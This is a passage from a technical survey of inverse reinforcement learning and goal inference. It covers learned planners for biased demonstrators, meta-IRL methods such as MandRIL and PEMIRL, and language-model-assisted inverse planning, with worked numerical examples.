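In the first version, the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in 7,000 tasks, learns the planner from them, and then infers the reward in 1,000 others. In the second, she doesn't know the reward in any of 8,000 tasks but assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. She first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

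Shah and colleagues used 14-by-14 grids and six types of simulated demonstrator, each with and without random noise, for 12 in total. One type planned optimally. Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, though one of them foresaw this temptation and planned around it. Another looked only a few steps ahead, and the last two were overconfident and underconfident about the outcomes of their moves. They scored each inferred reward by the return from planning with it, as a share of the maximum possible return.

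| Assumption about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned with no known rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Learned with no known rewards, starting at random | 2.6% |

The last row shows how much depends on the assumption that people are nearly optimal. When the walls moved, the network that started at random predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 63.6% for the network that started near optimal. Choosing between them by predictive accuracy would therefore favour the one that started at random, even though its inferred rewards were almost worthless.

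A drawback of learning the planner was that the network planned only approximately. Replacing it with an exact planning algorithm raised the score for the optimal demonstrator from 86.9%, the learned planner's score with known rewards, to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their results support this for the six demonstrators without noise, since the exact planner beat the learned one on all of them. But when the otherwise optimal demonstrator acted noisily, the exact planner scored 8.7% and the learned one 91.4%. The comparison doesn't include an exact planner designed for noisy demonstrators, which might have beaten both.

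All the demonstrators were simulated, and Shah and colleagues call their assumption of shared planning very strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. They suggest a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming a particular bias. Knowing a person's bias can even make it easier to infer what she wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever lies beyond it, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the one she prefers.

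Several papers from 2025 and 2026 specify the general form of people's errors and estimate or set only parts of it for each case. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes choosing a poor plan from executing a good one badly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a demonstrator attends to some features and neglects others, so the robot asks for more demonstrations that focus on the neglected ones. It assumes that both sets of demonstrations reflect the same reward but different levels of care. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to people's choices between pairs of model outputs, using a lower β for judgements it expects to be less reliable. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for a demonstrator who is still discovering what she likes, and assumes that her average error shrinks with experience.

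Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible, not a model of how errors arise. They keep every reward function that satisfies all the limits, so each additional demonstrator can only narrow the set. They also prove that a maximum-entropy method with a separate noise level for each demonstrator can stay wrong by a fixed amount on data where their own method's error is arbitrarily small. But somebody has to supply the limits, and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward. A constant reward satisfies any limit, so choosing a useful reward from the set requires a further assumption.

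## Training a reward function to adapt to a new task

The hierarchical methods need a distribution over rewards that a designer can write down. This is easy when the reward is a few weights on chosen features. But a neural network that computes rewards from camera images may have hundreds of thousands of parameters, and nobody knows what a sensible distribution over them looks like. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning (meta-IRL) doesn't require one. It trains a system on related tasks to infer the reward of a new task from a few demonstrations.

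### Practising on known tasks

Xu and colleagues call their method for choosing initial parameters MandRIL, short for Meta Reward and Intention Learning. It adapts model-agnostic meta-learning, a general technique from 2017.

Suppose a robot has demonstrations from many homes. MandRIL divides each home's demonstrations into a training set and a test set. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the maximum-entropy likelihood, so a lower loss means a better fit. Starting from random parameters θ, the algorithm repeats four steps:

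1. Pick a batch of homes, and give each one a copy of θ.
2. Adapt each copy to its home's training demonstrations with a gradient step of size α: φ_i = θ − α∇L_i^train(θ).
3. Measure the loss of the adapted parameters φ_i on the same home's test demonstrations.
4. Adjust θ to reduce the sum of these test losses, Σ_i L_i^test(φ_i).

The gradient in step 2 compares how often the demonstrator visits each state with how often a noisily rational agent would visit it under the current reward. The step raises the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more often than the agent does. To find the agent's visits, the algorithm has to solve the whole planning problem again each time the reward changes.

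Step 4 is harder because θ affects the test loss only through the adapted parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient for one home is

∇_θ L_i^test = (I − αH_i) × ∇_φ L_i^test(φ_i)

I is the identity matrix, and H_i contains the second derivatives of the training loss at θ. H_i depends on the curvature of the network's output with respect to its parameters and on how the agent's visits change with the reward, so the algorithm must differentiate through the planner as well as the network.

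For a new home, the robot starts from the final θ and takes gradient steps on the new owner's demonstrations. It then plans with the resulting reward.

A simpler method uses the same data to train one reward on all the homes at once, then fine-tunes it for the new home. Xu and colleagues call this average-gradient pretraining. In an invented example of how it can go wrong, half the owners want the mug near the window (a weight of 1) and half want it away from the window (a weight of −1). The network computes this weight as the product of two parameters, a × b, and the loss is half the squared error.

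The best single weight for all owners is 0. The network can produce it with a = 0 and b = 0, or with a = 1 and b = 0, and the pretraining loss is the same for both. But at a = 0 and b = 0 the gradient is zero for every owner, so no demonstration can change the network's parameters. From a = 1 and b = 0, one gradient step of size 1 sets b to exactly the weight the new owner wants. MandRIL would select the second starting point because it optimizes θ for the loss after adaptation.

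### Why a starting point acts as a prior

In the single-weight example from the hierarchical model, the earlier homes averaged 2.0 and the estimate from one demonstration in the new home was 0.5. The loss ½(φ − 0.5)² has gradient φ − 0.5, so one step from 2 with a step size of 0.5 gives 2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25. A Bayesian observer with a normal prior centred on 2 and as strong as the data would also answer 1.25, the midpoint of 2 and 0.5. A step size of 0.2 gives 1.7, which is the hierarchical model's estimate, so the step size plays the same role as the prior's variance in setting how far the weight moves toward the new data.

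The number of steps also affects how strongly the starting point acts as a prior. Each step of size 0.5 halves the remaining distance to the target, which is also 0.5. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, give a formula for the normal prior that would lead to the same answer as k steps. In this example, if the data have variance 1, the prior has variance 2^k − 1.

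| Steps | Adapted weight | Variance of the equivalent prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6875 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.5015 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 0.5000014 | 1,048,575 |

In the example, almost nothing of the starting point is left after 20 steps. Xu and colleagues found that MandRIL's performance on new tasks kept improving for up to 20 steps, even when they had trained it with only one. If their network behaved like the example, the prior would have vanished by then and MandRIL would do no better than training from scratch. It did much better in their experiments, so something from the starting point must have survived.

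There are two likely reasons. First, the steps were small, with sizes of 0.001 or 0.0005 in one set of experiments. How quickly training approaches the minimum depends on the step size multiplied by the curvature of the loss. If that product is 0.01 instead of 0.5, 20 steps leave 82% of the original distance to the minimum. Second, a network has many parameters, and a few demonstrations carry no information about most combinations of them. The loss is flat along those directions, so the parameters stay where they started however long training lasts. After many steps, the prior consists mainly of what the starting point determined and the new demonstrations don't, such as which patches of colour belong to one object. This is an inference from the mathematics, because Xu and colleagues did not measure how much of the starting point remained.

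The equivalence with a prior is exact only when the loss is quadratic, and Xu and colleagues call it a coarse approximation for deep networks. Even in the quadratic case, the width of the equivalent prior depends on the curvature of the new task's loss, whereas a real prior is fixed before the data arrive. The equivalent prior is widest in the directions where the new demonstrations are most informative. θ therefore does not correspond to a single distribution over rewards that a designer could inspect. MandRIL also returns only one reward function, with no measure of its uncertainty.

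A designer can make the pull towards earlier tasks last by adding it to the loss as a penalty. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖², where θ̄ is a starting point learned from related tasks. In the single-weight example with λ = 1, the answer is then 1.25 however many steps the training takes. They need the penalty because their system learns from a single trajectory that is still under way.

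In one test, Liu and Zhu learned θ̄ from 50 related tasks and applied the method to simulated robots that had to keep to an unknown target speed. Given a full trajectory of a running robot, the method had an average return of −215 with the penalty and −387 without it, compared with −182 for the expert. With the penalty, it came close to the expert after 40% of the trajectory, compared with more than 90% without it.

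Their penalty differs from a Bayesian prior in that it grows with the data. They add a share of it for each observed action, with the same discount as that action's likelihood. A Bayesian prior would have less influence as the trajectory got longer.

### What MandRIL achieved

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL in SpriteWorld, a set of maps with pictures of buildings and characters from the game StarCraft. Each task has three of these sprites, one goal and two obstacles. Touching an obstacle carries a penalty of 8, while grass carries a penalty of 2 and dirt a penalty of 1. The network has to infer the goal and the penalties from an 80-by-80 image and a few demonstrations. They then rearranged the sprites, so that memorising the demonstrated path would not help, and measured how much return an agent lost by planning with the inferred reward.

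With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL lost much less than any alternative, including on maps with sprites that never appeared in training. Training from scratch was the next best method and did as well as MandRIL with 20 or more demonstrations. Two other meta-learning networks, which took the demonstrations as an input instead of taking gradient steps on them, fitted the original arrangement but did badly in the new one.

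The second test used simulated houses from the SUNCG dataset. In NAV tasks, the agent has to go to an object or a room. In PICK tasks, it also has to pick up an object and carry it somewhere else. There were 1,004 training tasks, and each new task came with five demonstrations. The table gives success rates.

| Method | PICK, known houses | NAV, known houses | PICK, new houses | NAV, new houses |
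|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| From scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Average-gradient pretraining | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

Most of the benefit is on PICK. On NAV in new houses, all three adapted methods score within 1.3 points of each other. MandRIL's starting point is nearly useless as a reward for PICK until it adapts (last row).

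The paper also reports overall success rates for MandRIL of 77.3% in known houses and 82.6% in new ones, but these don't follow from the separate rates. Judging from the other rows, PICK tasks made up about half the tasks in known houses and about a third in new ones. With those proportions, MandRIL's overall rates should be about 72% and 80%. MandRIL would still beat training from scratch, which scored 65.4% and 76.5%, but by less than the printed figures suggest.

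Training from scratch is a stronger baseline here than its name suggests. It uses only five demonstrations, but the algorithm evaluates the reward on every view in the house, about 2,258 images on average, so the network is exposed to many varied images.

### Inferring which task it is

MandRIL needs demonstrations sorted by task, and an environment small and well understood enough for exact planning. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEMIRL, a method that removes both requirements. PEMIRL assumes that tasks differ in a hidden variable m, such as the position of a goal. It learns from unsorted demonstrations, with no information about what m represents or what values it can take.

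PEMIRL trains three networks together. One infers m from a demonstration τ, and q(m | τ) is the probability it gives to each value. The second computes a reward f(s, a, m), and the third is a policy that also depends on m. Training maximises

−E[KL(p_expert(τ | m) ‖ p_f(τ | m))] + E[log q(m | τ)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The first term therefore favours rewards under which noisily rational behaviour looks like the demonstrations. With this term alone, the reward network could learn one average reward for all tasks without using m.

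The second term prevents this by measuring how well the first network can recover m from a trajectory generated under the reward for that m. Recovery is possible only if different values of m lead to different behaviour. Apart from a constant, this term is a lower bound on the mutual information between m and τ (how much each reveals about the other).

Computing p_f exactly would require summing over all trajectories, so PEMIRL approximates it with adversarial training. A classifier built from the reward network learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own trajectories, while the policy learns to produce trajectories that the classifier mistakes for demonstrations. This method doesn't need a known model of the environment, but *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of adversarial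 training is often unstable and sensitive to its settings.

From one demonstration of a new task, PEMIRL infers m and feeds it into the reward network, without training the reward further. The prior is then the family of rewards the network can produce as m varies. More demonstrations can improve the estimate of m but can't produce a reward outside this family, whereas MandRIL can keep moving its reward away from the starting point.

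Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on simulated tasks such as steering a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" forwards or backwards, and pushing a mug to a target. When the environment stayed the same, PEMIRL's policy did about as well as the better of two methods that learn only to imitate. It had an advantage when they changed the environment after the demonstration, by moving the maze's barrier to the other side or by shortening and disabling two of the ant's legs. The table gives average returns (higher is better).

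| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL's policy, unchanged | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy trained on one reward learned from all tasks | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

The unchanged policy kept steering towards the old gap in the maze. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward could find the other route by trial and error because the reward represented the goal rather than the path. The result for the ant is weaker. It walked in the right direction but earned less than half the expert's return. Practice in the changed environment does not by itself explain the new policies' success, because a policy that practised there with a single reward for all tasks failed.

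### Meta-IRL since 2023

Later work has extended both approaches. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on the hidden task variable and lets tasks differ in their starting states and transition probabilities as well as their rewards. In *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zhu (2024) learn separate priors for rewards and constraints. A constraint here is a limit on a total cost that the demonstrator respects while pursuing the reward. They adapt the reward by a gradient step, as in MandRIL, and adapt the constraints under a penalty for moving away from their prior.

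A practical difficulty is that PEMIRL has to act in the environments of its training tasks. Somebody may have recordings of robots cleaning many rooms without being able to rebuild the rooms. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, use only the recordings from related tasks, plus a few demonstrations of the new task and the chance to practise it. Their reward has two parts:

R(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

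Here d is a network trained on all the tasks to judge whether an action fits the task in a given demonstration, and p estimates how many steps a state is from one the expert would visit. The second part therefore rewards the agent for moving back toward states the expert would visit. With p fixed and no discounting, this part is potential shaping, so the information about what the person wants has to come from d.

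On nine simulated tasks, such as opening doors and stacking blocks, this method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, against 11.0% for PEMIRL. Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's score to meta-training, which used up a fixed training budget. PEMIRL's meta-training is meant to serve many new tasks, but here there was only one at a time. Anyone with a single new task faces the same problem. In their maze, copying the few new demonstrations without using any related tasks succeeded 53.6% of the time, against 15.4% for PEMIRL.

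They also varied the number of related tasks for block stacking. Going from two to four helped, but going from four to eight made little difference.

### When the training tasks mislead

Training on related tasks can make a system perform worse on a new one, which is known as negative transfer. Average-gradient pretraining did worse than training from scratch in both of Xu and colleagues' test domains. A plausible explanation for the SpriteWorld result, which they didn't test, is that the pretrained network learned to avoid sprites in general. Each map has one goal and two obstacles, so across all the maps a sprite is usually something to avoid. The demonstrations of a new task must then reverse that tendency for whichever sprite is now the goal.

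MandRIL avoided negative transfer on average in these experiments, but its training minimises an average loss, which can hide harm to unusual people, as with the hierarchical prior. Detecting any harm requires comparing the method with a system that learns only from the new demonstrations. Yu and colleagues mainly compare PEMIRL with methods trained on all the tasks, so their results show that it uses related tasks better than those methods do, but not whether it needs them.

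A new task may also differ from anything in training. Xu and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, as is standard in meta-learning, and most tests satisfy this assumption. Liu and Zhu's robots trained on target speeds between 0 and 3 and were tested on new ones between 1.5 and 2. MandRIL's tests with new sprites and new houses are harder, but they change the appearance of things more than the demonstrator's preferences. In every SpriteWorld task the demonstrator prefers dirt to grass and avoids the other two sprites, and nobody tested a demonstrator who prefers grass.

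In the single-weight example, suppose a new owner wants drinks close to the electronics, with a weight of −1. One step of size 0.5 from the starting point of 2 gives 0.5, so the robot still moves the mug away from the laptop. A second step gives −0.25, which at least has the right sign. More steps would help this owner, but they would also make the robot overfit to a single clumsy demonstration from a typical owner. Liu and Zhu prove that their method with constraints has a small error on a new task if the task is "close" to the training tasks. This helps only if the designer has some reason to think the new task is close, and a few demonstrations may not show whether it is.

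Mistakes that all the demonstrators share are harder to notice, because the held-out demonstrations contain them too. If people in every home habitually carry mugs along the same needlessly long route, the outer loss favours a starting point that treats the long route as desirable. The MandRIL and PEMIRL experiments could not reveal this problem, because their demonstrators were programs that had planned or trained with the true reward.

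Finally, a prior can't contain a norm that no training task tested. Xu and colleagues hope that related tasks will teach a robot what people always want, such as avoiding obstacles and keeping a reasonable distance from humans. Suppose none of the training homes has a cat, and the reward includes a weight for keeping away from cats. This weight doesn't affect the likelihood of any demonstration, so its gradient is always zero and it keeps its random initial value, however many homes without cats are added. A new owner's demonstrations won't change it either, unless she has a cat. In a neural network, the reward for a cat would instead depend on what the cat resembles, perhaps a cushion.

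For the demonstrations to show that people avoid disturbing a cat, the shortest path has to be one that would disturb it. If the cat in the training homes always sleeps in another room, the demonstrations don't show this. Xu and colleagues handled a similar problem in their test maps by placing the sprites away from the edges, so that the agent would have to steer around them. In PEMIRL's maze, however, the barrier physically blocks the way, so the experiment doesn't test whether the reward captures anything the agent could do but shouldn't.

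*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a learned reward guarantees good behaviour under new transition probabilities and constraints only if it matches the true reward up to an added constant. Designers can bring the learned reward closer to this by building training tasks in which the demonstrator has to give something up to follow a norm, but only for norms that somebody has thought of.

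## Using a language model to propose and weigh goals

A robot trained only in homes without cats learns nothing about how people treat cats, but a language model's training text contains a great deal about cats, coffee and laptops, including what people usually want to do with them. Researchers have brought this information into goal inference mainly through inverse planning, which infers a person's goal by finding the goal that would make her actions a sensible plan. A goal here is a simple kind of reward function that rewards reaching certain states and usually penalizes each step on the way.

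### Inverse planning as a procedure

Inverse planning has four steps:

1. List the goals the person might have.
2. Give each goal a prior probability.
3. For each goal, plan how to reach it, and use the plan to calculate the likelihood of the observed actions.
4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

After each new action, the observer repeats the last two steps. A language model can propose the goals, assign their priors or estimate the likelihoods.

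*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a game show. The gold trophy is 2 steps east of the player, the silver one is 3 steps south and the bronze one is 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. NIPE makes each trophy's prior inversely proportional to the cost of reaching it, and its likelihood assumes noisy rationality. The table works through the example with β = 1, assuming she can only step north, south, east or west.

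| Trophy | Steps away | Prior | Likelihood of four steps south | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 2 | 0.48 | 0.00002 | 0.00 |
| Silver | 3 | 0.32 | 0.090 | 0.37 |
| Bronze | 5 | 0.19 | 0.256 | 0.63 |

Bronze starts as the least probable trophy and ends as the most probable, because someone who wanted the silver trophy would have had no reason to walk past it. The people in the experiment also chose bronze. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured silver when used without NIPE.

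NIPE uses a language model, GPT-3.5, only to translate an English description of the course into code, including rules such as which keys open which doors, and not for any of the three jobs. Ordinary planning software does the rest. Across 18 such descriptions, NIPE's probabilities had a correlation of 0.927 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4's ratings and 0.100 for GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's correlation was close to zero when each door opened only with a key of a different colour.

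But NIPE's prior contains no information about what people value. It would be the same if the silver trophy were replaced with something worthless. Ying and colleagues warn that language models might favor gold because people usually consider it more valuable. They treat this as a possible bias in their test, but a real contestant might have the same preference, and a pretrained model could add this kind of information to a prior.

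A later system, LIRAS, relies more on the language model. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a written description and a series of pictures, then writes a program describing the environment and the person in it, including the person's possible goals. The prior is uniform, and a planner computes the likelihoods. LIRAS agreed with people's judgements better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did on six of nine measures.

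Gemini, the smaller model, needed the explicit calculation. When it wrote the same programs but estimated the answers itself, its correlation with people's judgements about one character's beliefs fell from 0.80 to 0.03. Stronger models seem to need the calculation less. In a game similar to NIPE's, with keys that open doors of a different colour, o3 had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for LIRAS.

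### Why a proposal is not a prior

An observer can't always list every goal. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies a game called Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses it. Nine to eleven blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words, and exact inverse planning has to simulate a plan for each one.

Their method, open-ended SIPS (Sequential Inverse Plan Search), considers only a few words at a time. An n-gram model, a simple language model that predicts each letter from the few before it, proposes words that would complete the letters already on the table. Suppose someone puts "i" on top of "nk". The n-gram model may propose "pink". If she then puts "t" on top of "p", the planner lowers the probability of "pink", because someone spelling it would not cover a letter she still needs. The n-gram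 model alone would not lower it, since "pink" is still a good completion of "ink".

The proposal distribution, from which the system draws candidate goals, need not match the prior. Open-ended SIPS corrects for the difference by giving each proposed goal an importance weight:

weight = prior × likelihood / proposal probability

An invented version of the mug example shows why the division matters. When asked why someone might carry a mug around a desk in a curve, a language model proposes "protect the laptop" 80% of the time and "bring the colleague a drink" 20% of the time, perhaps because people write so often about coffee on keyboards. In this office the two goals are equally common, so each has a prior of 0.5. The observed path has a likelihood of 0.2 under the first goal and 0.6 under the second. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.10 and 0.30, so by Bayes' rule the posterior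 probabilities are 25% for protecting the laptop and 75% for bringing the drink.

The table shows what happens with 100 proposals.

| Goal | Proposals | Weight of each | Total weight | Share | Share if proposals serve as the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the laptop | 80 | 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 10 | 25% | 57% |
| Bring the colleague a drink | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 | 75% | 43% |

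The last column comes from weighting each proposal by its likelihood alone, which gives totals of 80 × 0.2 = 16 and 20 × 0.6 = 12. The robot would then favor the wrong goal only because the model proposes it more often.

A similar mistake occurs when the model sees the actions before it proposes goals. Suppose it takes them into account perfectly and proposes the two goals 25% and 75% of the time. If the observer treats these proposals as a prior and multiplies by the likelihoods again, she counts the same evidence twice and gets 10% and 90%. Open-ended SIPS also bases its proposals on the latest action, but it avoids double counting by dividing by the proposal probability.

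Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared open-ended SIPS with the guesses of 100 people in 16 scenarios. They measured overlap by summing, over all words, the smaller of the two probabilities that the method and the people gave each word, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no words in common. Open-ended SIPS scored 0.33–0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word and 0.30–0.32 for the n-gram proposals without a planner. The overlap between two groups of people was only 0.44.

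These differences are small, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the methods' settings to maximise overlap with people. A method also scores higher on this measure if it repeats people's mistakes. In some scenarios the first few moves suggest a wrong word, and both the participants and open-ended SIPS were slow to abandon it. This supports open-ended SIPS as an account of how people think, but a robot would do better to avoid the mistake.

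The result about the prior is more useful for taking a prior from a language model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based theirs on how often each word occurs in ordinary text. The raw frequencies fitted people's guesses poorly, and flattening them with a temperature of 4 gave the best fit. In the usual form of this flattening, a word that is 10,000 times as common as another becomes only 10 times as probable. People expect a much wider range of words in a word game than in ordinary writing. How often something appears in text can therefore be a poor guide to how often people aim for it in a particular situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest deriving both the prior and the proposals from people's guesses instead.

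### Letting the model judge the actions

A planner needs exact rules for what each action does, and nobody has written such rules for tasks like choosing lunch. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) therefore introduces LAIP, a method that uses a language model to estimate the likelihoods as well as propose the goals.

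In the first test, a person can choose between a Chinese, a Japanese and a Mexican restaurant. She passes up the Chinese one, goes far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that she likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about her preferences in advance. At each step, it estimated how probable her available moves were under each hypothesis, and the system used these estimates to update the probability of each hypothesis.

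LAIP gave the best explanation a final probability of 48.4%. Without LAIP, GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly and 11.9% when prompted to reason step by step. The twenty hypotheses started with equal probabilities of 5%, so the direct answer rated the best explanation as less likely than it was at the start. When the Japanese restaurant was open and she turned back anyway, LAIP gave the same hypothesis 0.3%, which is sensible because someone who loved Japanese food would have gone in.

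Gelpí and colleagues then tried seven language models on ten walks and compared the results with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. When ordinary code applied Bayes' rule, the correlations ranged from 0.55 for Llama 3 8B to 0.96 for GPT-4o mini. When GPT-3.5 had to combine the probabilities itself, its correlation fell from 0.62 to −0.02, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.97. For weaker models, then, much of LAIP's benefit comes from using code to apply Bayes' rule.

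Their last test had no fixed set of actions. An office worker watches a colleague's lunches to find out where to book her birthday party. In three of the four scenes, the colleague, played by another language model, eats something other than her favourite food because she is ill or has little choice. LAIP assigned about 37% probability to two of her real favourites, Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o, answering directly, assigned them less than 5% and gave 62% to hypotheses about cheap, plain or comforting food. LAIP did better because it estimated how probable each lunch was under each hypothesis. Someone who loves Thai food will also eat a burger in a small town that sells nothing else, so the burger is weak evidence against Thai food.

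Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) use a language model for almost every step in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. Their method, thought-tracing, keeps four written hypotheses about a person's mental state. The hypotheses start with equal weights, and after each action the model rewrites them and judges how well each one explains that action.

They tested thought-tracing on stories about a person searching a home for an object. With thought-tracing alone, all four language models answered more questions about the person's beliefs correctly, but fewer about her goals. GPT-4o's accuracy on goals fell from 39.8% to 37.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 42.9% to 27.6%. When the models also reasoned step by step about the traces, three of the four did better on goals than they had without either technique.

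One possible cause of the weak results is double counting. The model writes each hypothesis after seeing an action and then weighs it by how well it explains the same action. Kim and colleagues left out full importance weights because most companies' interfaces don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate them. They also replaced the names of rooms and objects in these stories with letters, since some stories put things in odd places, such as a remote control in a fridge. This kept the model from using most of what it knows about where people keep things and why they look for them, so the test shows little about how useful that knowledge would be.

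What someone says can also be evidence about her goal. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GOOD, a system that keeps a list of possible goals in plain English during a conversation. To estimate a goal's likelihood, GOOD has a language model play a person with that goal and measures the probability the model assigns to the real person's words. For example, "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles.

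### Reading a prior out of a model

The table shows where each system gets its goals, priors and likelihoods.

| System | Goals | Prior | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPE | Written description | Falls with the cost of reaching the goal | Planner |
| LIRAS | Language model | Uniform | Planner |
| Open-ended SIPS | n-gram model | Flattened word frequencies | Planner |
| LAIP | Language model | Uniform in the main results | Language model |
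| Thought-tracing | Language model | Equal starting weights | Language model |
| GOOD, first version | Language model | Equal, in effect | Language model |

None of the main results depends on a prior written by a large language model. LAIP can use one, and Gelpí and colleagues plot the results in an appendix, but they don't give the numbers. GOOD's likelihood formula divides by the total over all the goals, which turns it into a posterior with equal priors. The success of these systems is therefore evidence that language models can propose goals, describe situations and judge actions, but not that they can accurately estimate how common each goal is. An observer needs that estimate when two goals explain the actions equally well.

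Equal priors don't avoid the problem, because they depend on how the model happens to divide up the possibilities. The 20 hypotheses about the colleague's lunches include one that she loves comfort food and another that she prefers simple home cooking and "comfort food classics". With equal priors, comfort food would start at 10% and Thai food at 5%, only because comfort food is on the list twice.

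A designer who wants the model's own prior has at least four ways to get it.

The most direct way to weigh goals with a language model is to read its token probabilities. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole phrase. But the result depends on how the goal is worded. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token description of a goal gets 0.125, and an eight-token description of the same goal gets 0.004. GOOD largely avoids this problem because it compares the probability of one fixed sentence under different goals. Token probabilities therefore suit likelihoods better than priors. The designer could also label the goals A, B and C and read the probabilities of the letters, although the order of the options might then affect the answer.

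Asking the model for percentages works even when a company hides the token probabilities. Kim and colleagues found that a scale of six verbal options, from very likely to very unlikely, gave better and more stable likelihoods than token probabilities did. But a coarse scale limits how much a single action can change the odds between two hypotheses. Their top option stands for about 90% and their bottom one for less than 10%. If the bottom one counts as 5%, an action can change the odds by a factor of at most 18, even when it is much stronger evidence than that.

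Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. The counts estimate the proposal distribution, which depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Suppose each goal is a single token, and the model gives two goals probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they would get 94% and 6%, and at 2 they would get 67% and 33%. The designer has to decide which of these distributions to use as the prior. Counting is also inefficient for rare goals, since a goal with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples.

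The fourth way, iterated in-context learning, estimates the prior without asking the model for it. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths applied it to language models in 2024. The experimenter gives the model a piece of evidence, and the model guesses the goal behind it. The experimenter then generates new evidence from that goal and gives it to the model in a new conversation, and the model guesses again. If each guess is a random draw from the model's posterior, the guesses in a long chain follow its prior.

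Suppose a model's prior for someone entering a kitchen is 70% tea and 30% a snack. A tea drinker goes to the kettle first with probability 0.9, and a snacker does so with probability 0.2. Otherwise they open the fridge. If the model samples each guess from its posterior, the next guess is "tea" 84% of the time after a guess of "tea" and 36% of the time after a guess of "snack". The chain then settles at 70% tea, which is the prior. But a model that always gives its best guess would guess "tea" after every kettle and "snack" after every fridge. The chain would then settle at 67% tea whether the prior was 70% or 50%, so it would reflect the likelihoods instead of the prior.

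If the four methods disagree, a designer who refers to the model's prior has to say how she obtained it. In the mug example, sampling gave 80% and 20%. If the same model stated 50% and 50% when asked, the posterior for "protect the laptop" would be 57% with one prior and 25% with the other, so the robot would act on a different goal depending on which prior it used.

To test whether the methods agree, the designer could fix a list of goals that don't overlap and use each method to get a distribution over them. She would then repeat each method with the goals reordered and reworded. A difference between two methods matters only if it is larger than the differences between repetitions of one method. She can also check each set of answers for consistency. The probability of "make tea" should equal the sum of the probabilities of "make green tea" and "make any other tea", and a posterior the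 model outputs should match the one calculated with Bayes' rule from the prior and likelihoods it outputs.

Some evidence suggests that the form of the question matters. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of GOOD, had language models rank 20 candidate answers to each of 30 multiple-choice questions. The candidates were four rewordings of each of the five options. When the models compared candidates in pairs and chose the more likely one, they ranked a correct answer first every time. When they were asked for the most likely candidate, or for a probability for each, they did so only 56–63% of the time.

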